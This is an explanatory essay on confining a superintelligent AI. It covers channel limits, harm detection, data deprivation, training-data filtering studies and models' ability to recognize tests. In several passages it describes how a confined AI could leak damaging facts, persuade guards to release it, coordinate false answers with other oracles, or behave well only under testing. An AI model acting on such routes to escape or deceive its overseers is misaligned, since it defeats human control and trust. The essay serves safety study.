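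Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, accepts that allowing only short answers limits how much information escapes but denies that it necessarily limits the harm. Unlike an ordinary program, one that can reason about its owner's aims has a reason to leak the most damaging part of a customer's record. If the program and its owner both know which fact would matter most, they do not need to use any of the channel's capacity to agree on what to send. One bit can then reveal whether a person has a particular diagnosis, even if the full record contains millions of bits.

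A limit on leaked bits supports a limit on harm, Schroeder de Witt argues, only if at least one of the following conditions holds:

- the sender does not act strategically;
- the sender and receiver lack the common knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact;
- the channel's remaining capacity is smaller than the information content of the most harmful fact available.

The capacity condition is easy to meet when harm depends on many details, as it might with a long technical design, but very strict when harm depends on a single fact. If 1% of customers have the diagnosis, learning whether a given customer has it conveys about 0.08 bits on average. A channel that carried one bit per customer would need to lose more than nine-tenths of its capacity, which would leave it of little use for anything else.

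Schroeder de Witt's argument concerns two cooperating agents, so it applies only partly to an oracle whose human operators are trying to resist it. The operators have not agreed with the oracle on a harmful fact, so the common-knowledge condition may protect them. It would protect them less if another AI system read the answers. The argument also weakens Bostrom's plan to compare several oracles, because machines that share enough background knowledge might settle on the same false answer without communicating.

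If human operators ask whether an AI is safe to release, a false "yes" takes only one bit and could be catastrophic, while a thousand bits about the digits of pi could be harmless. A project therefore has to restrict the questions as well as the answers, and decide in advance how it will act on answers it cannot check.

### Can a program detect harm in advance?

A test that predicts whether an oracle will cause harm could make its output safer, but Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no such test is correct for every program and input.

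Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can do this correctly in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program that runs any chosen calculation, T, in isolation and does something harmful if and only if T finishes. Anyone with a perfect harm detector could use it on this program to find out whether T finishes, whatever calculation T is. Turing showed that this is impossible, so a perfect harm detector cannot exist.

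They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general, which would mean stopping a machine whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise.

The usual reply is that a project needs to verify only the system it is building. A program that prints "yes" and stops will obviously halt, even though Turing proved that no general method can decide whether every program halts. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this point, and their example of "busy beavers" illustrates it. A busy beaver is the simple computing machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, but people can solve particular cases. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues listed the five-state case as open, with about 40 machines unresolved. The Busy Beaver Challenge,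 an online collaboration, settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this helps with superintelligence. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification, works on restricted kinds of programs and inputs. But a machine for dealing with epidemics or climate change would need flexible software and information about the whole world. They conclude that people would have to accept some chance of error, however small. Their objection is practical and does not follow from the halting problem.

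Turing's result also matters less for a short-answer oracle than for a machine that acts freely. Instead of verifying the oracle, a project could verify a small program that controls its output, proving that this program passes on only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" whatever the oracle does. It could also refuse to run any software that lacked a safety proof. That policy would reject some harmless programs, but Turing's result rules out only a test that never makes a mistake in either direction. Defining harm would be harder, and Alfonseca and colleagues assume someone has already done it. For an oracle, the definition would have to cover what people do in response to its answers.

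## Restricting what the system can learn

A project can limit what a machine learns instead of what it sends out. Bostrom treats this as stunting, because it makes the machine less capable rather than confining it. His example is a superintelligence with no sensors, whose memory holds only facts about petroleum engineering or peptide chemistry (p. 136). Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some are useful drugs. A machine that knew only peptide chemistry could apparently design such drugs without learning that there are people it could deceive.

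### The stunting dilemma

Every form of stunting makes a machine less useful, and Bostrom thinks the right amount is hard to find (pp. 135–136). A machine that is stunted too little might work out how to make itself more intelligent and then take over the world. Too much stunting makes it "just another piece of dumb software", and the danger then comes from another project's system.

Data deprivation seems like a way to make an AI safer, because a machine could be brilliant at chemistry and ignorant of everything else. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 13*, one participant proposed a list of taboo subjects that included weapons, genetics, chip design and programming languages. A monitoring program would censor the AI's inputs to keep out all code, and would delete anything resembling code in its memory. The participant expected that such an AI, if it escaped onto the internet, would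 need several weeks to learn how to break into computers. Another participant replied that understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence, so the AI could build the equivalent of a program in its memory without ever having seen one. The proposer agreed that the AI would be of limited use.

Bostrom accepts some stunting as a temporary aid. Limits on hardware or particular mental faculties could slow an AI's progress during development and let its makers test it at several levels of ability. He does not list data deprivation among these examples, and he says relying on it as the main check on a superintelligence would be imprudent.

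### What a chemistry data set reveals

His main objection is that no fact belongs to only one subject. What a reasoner can learn from a fact depends on what it already knows. For instance, a solvent's boiling point is a fact about chemistry, but it varies with air pressure. A reasoner that understood this could use the figure to estimate the pressure in the chemists' laboratories, and so learn something about the planet's atmosphere.

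A data set also contains information about the people who compiled it. Bostrom suggests that a machine could infer the state of human science from which facts the data set includes and which it omits. It might then work out what instruments the chemists had, how people manufactured them, and what kinds of brains and societies produced the research. For example, measurements to six decimal places imply an instrument that precise. If the results stop abruptly at a certain size of molecule, either the instruments could not handle larger ones or someone has removed the rest.

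A machine with no data could still examine itself. Its source code reflects its makers' design choices, and it could time its own calculations to learn how quickly it reaches different parts of its memory and how much data its internal connections carry (note 19). It could also count the random errors in its circuits.

Bostrom even suggests that a superintelligence might deduce a lot about the world from the mere fact that it exists. It could imagine various laws of physics and consider what planets, life and societies each would produce, how those societies would try to control a machine like itself, and how those attempts might fail. It would favour the simpler of these possible worlds. In one formal version of this preference, the Solomonoff prior (note 20), a world that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a weight of roughly 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

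Some of these arguments are stronger than others. A machine would have good reason to conclude that somebody with instruments had compiled its chemistry database. Deducing human society from physics is much more speculative, since the same laws allow a vast number of different histories. Bostrom says only that a superintelligence might manage it. This supports his conclusion that data deprivation "does not guarantee safety", but does not show that data deprivation would usually fail. In practice, it is difficult for the people who select the data to predict what a more intelligent reader could infer from it. John Danaher's commentary for the IEET similarly says that data may bear on other fields in ways that people do not fully understand.

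### What missing information can protect

Intelligence cannot always make up for missing information. Suppose that a lock opens only to a key of n binary digits, that its maker chose each digit by tossing a fair coin, and that a machine knows m of them. Every way of filling in the rest is equally likely, so the chance of guessing the key in one attempt is

2^−(n − m).

If the key has 128 binary digits and the machine knows 100 of them, its chance of guessing the rest in one try is about one in 268 million. A superintelligence is no better at guessing them than anyone else, because the digits have no pattern.

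"Input boxing" means controlling an AI by limiting how much information it has about its surroundings. If escaping takes at least I_X bits of information about the outside world, and the machine has only I_T bits at time T, it cannot reliably escape as long as I_T is smaller than I_X. The case for input boxing is that this limit would hold however intelligent the machine became.

Control theory gives some support to restricting what a system can learn. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a much-criticized theorem that anything which regulates a system well must contain a model of it. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd later showed that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could without that information. One counterexample is a short password that unlocks a long message, since a few bits then lead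 to many more. Supporters of input boxing reply that the password helps only if the machine can then read the message, which the box is supposed to prevent.

Even if the key is random, the lock must limit the number of attempts, because a machine that could try a million keys a second would find the 28 missing binary digits in under five minutes. The key must also be truly random. Many programs generate long keys from a shorter number called a seed, and someone who knows the program would have only about 4.3 billion possible values to try for a 128-digit key made from a 32-digit seed. Bostrom raises this problem for his secret reward tokens, and adds that traces of a truly random number might survive in an observer's brain or in the device that generated it (note 12).

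Most of the outside world is far more predictable than a random key. Learning a fact that seemed to have probability p gives log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a fact that a machine already considers 99% likely gives it only about 0.01 bits. How much information the machine lacks therefore depends on how well it guesses, and a more intelligent machine may guess better. It could expect its guards to be curious, get tired and worry about blame even if it had never observed a guard.

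Escape may not depend on one exact piece of information. If one in a thousand possible messages would persuade a guard to release the machine, it needs about 10 bits of knowledge or luck to find one, and less if it can try several. Causing damage can take even less information. For example, someone can burn down a library without having read the books.

Withholding information is most promising where harm depends on random secrets, such as passwords, and least promising where it depends on physics or general human behavior. Information is hard to withhold completely, because a low-resolution camera that lets a machine read its instructions may also pick up magnetic fields, background radiation and vibrations from nearby voices.

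### Facts that a machine can compute

Counting missing bits doesn't measure how hard it is to work something out from the information one already has. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who could factor that number could calculate the private key without further information, so no bits of the key are missing. Only the difficulty of the calculation protects it, and a superintelligence might find a better method.

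A project could try to restrict calculations as well as observations. An overseer program that is better at prediction than the AI could check every calculation before the AI runs it, and reject any whose result would make the human operators much easier to predict. In principle, the AI could then look for a cure for cancer without learning how to manipulate the people who judge its proposals.

The scheme has several weaknesses. The system can learn from each rejection that the calculation would have revealed something about people. An approved calculation might contain a superintelligence that searches for gaps in the overseer's predictions. Results that seemed harmless when the overseer approved them could reveal something about people when combined with later ones. The overseer might also have to reject general mathematical tools, such as a faster way to solve systems of equations, because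 they help with modelling almost anything, including people.

Restricting what the AI can learn also conflicts with its purpose. To find a treatment that people would accept, the AI has to learn something about what people accept. An overseer strict enough to prevent this learning would also prevent the AI from finding the treatment, which is the stunting dilemma again.

### Filtering a language model's training data

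Language models let researchers test part of the argument, because the models learn most of what they know from text that developers select. Removing hazardous text before training is the closest current practice to data deprivation, though developers do it mostly to stop people from misusing a model, not to contain a superintelligence.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. To filter out text related to biological weapons, they flagged documents that contained at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the main training set. In the final phase of training, a looser version used a second program to check flagged documents and removed about half as many as the stricter filter. The filtering took less than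 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of hazardous biology in which they could not compare the possible answers. Their performance on other subjects was not noticeably worse. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that were given safeguards after ordinary training.

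The filtered models could still use the facts when given them. They did well on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when they could read the relevant abstract. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented this. But no safeguard in the study withstood further training combined with access to the abstracts.

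O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could look up the facts without a model, so the model might add little to the danger. This is reassuring about misuse but not about containment, because the filter removed the facts and left the ability to apply them. A superintelligence filtered in the same way might need only brief access to a library to learn what was removed.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried giving models false information instead of none, by having another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors. This did not reliably suppress the knowledge, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test, in which case the higher scores may not reflect real knowledge.

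Filtering whole documents can miss short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

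The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting compute to about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not do noticeably worse in other subjects.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is evidence against the idea that a larger model will reconstruct whatever its developers leave out. However, even the largest model was very small by current standards. The tests also measured what the models had learned from text, not what a more capable system might discover through long reasoning or experiments.

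### Inferring what the data leaves out

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave clues to it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 extra training on the distances between known cities and five hidden cities, including Paris and Lagos, which were given code names such as "City 50337". Each known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden city it was paired with, and none of the 25,225 training examples identified a hidden city.

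After this training, GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. It could often pick out a typical local food as well. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks both attempted. But the ability was unreliable, especially for more complicated patterns, and Treutlein and colleagues thought at the time that models were unlikely to use it in situations that mattered for safety.

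The models were also inefficient. Three exact distances are normally enough to locate a point on a globe, but GPT-3.5 had about 5,000 slightly inaccurate ones for each city. A superintelligence would presumably need far fewer than 5,000.

The result depended on GPT-3.5's original training, which had included text about Paris, so the distances only had to single out a city it had already learned about. A model trained without any geography could not have produced the name "Paris" from any number of distances, though it might have been able to draw a map. This fits Bostrom's point about background knowledge, but it also suggests that withholding a whole subject may work much better than withholding one fact.

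According to later experiments in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), language models can also use facts stated in earlier training to draw inferences about examples of behaviour. A model that had not learned those facts could infer little from the same examples.

Narrow training data can also reveal a much wider setting. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century bird names, which led it to behave more generally as if it came from that century. This resembles Bostrom's chemistry example, since the list of birds contained information about the society that had named them. Again, the model had presumably already read about the nineteenth century.

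Betley and colleagues also trained models to make particular kinds of choices, such as always taking the risky option. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), some of these models could then describe themselves as risky. This shows that a model can learn something about itself that its training data never stated, though that is far from deducing facts about the world from its own circuits.

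People who censor a data set may leave traces of what they know. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless outputs contain some information about the secret. An AI trained to exploit this extracted full US Social Security numbers from agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These leaks came from models' outputs, so they are only an analogy for clues in training data. But the censor is in a similar position, because the secret affects which harmless material the censor keeps.

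### Recognizing a test

Developers often want to hide from a model that they are testing it. If the model can tell, it could behave well during the test and differently afterward, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. The contents of a test may reveal that it is a test, just as a chemistry data set may reveal something about the chemists.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) credit Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of this ability. In that study, nine leading models judged whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from tests or real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

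Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, using the questions that best brought out each model's ability. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three developers did best, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. Size may explain part of Anthropic's increase, because its earlier model was small and its later one large.

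Writing style affected the judgements. In one part of the study, all the models rated real conversations as more realistic when a Claude model had written the replies. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. A model may therefore seem to recognize tests when it is partly recognizing another model's style.

In these experiments, models were asked directly whether a transcript came from a test, so the results do not show how often a model would consider the question unprompted, or whether it would act on the answer. A model could also pretend not to know, and its score would then understate its ability. Li and colleagues cite other evidence that the ability to recognize tests affects behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming.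 Several other groups changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering internal activity associated with recognizing a test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it examined had internal activity that differed between test prompts and real ones. A simple classifier could use this activity to tell the prompts apart with a score above 0.7, and it worked to some extent even on models that had not yet been trained as assistants. The test prompts and real prompts came from different collections, so the classifier may have detected differences in subject or style. But a model could use those same differences to recognize a test.

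Developers could make tests harder for a model to recognize by keeping descriptions of them out of its training data and basing them on real conversations. This modest use of data deprivation would aim to make test results more accurate while leaving the model's other knowledge of the world unrestricted. It would fail if the model could still recognize a test by its style, or infer from its general knowledge of AI development how its makers would probably test it.
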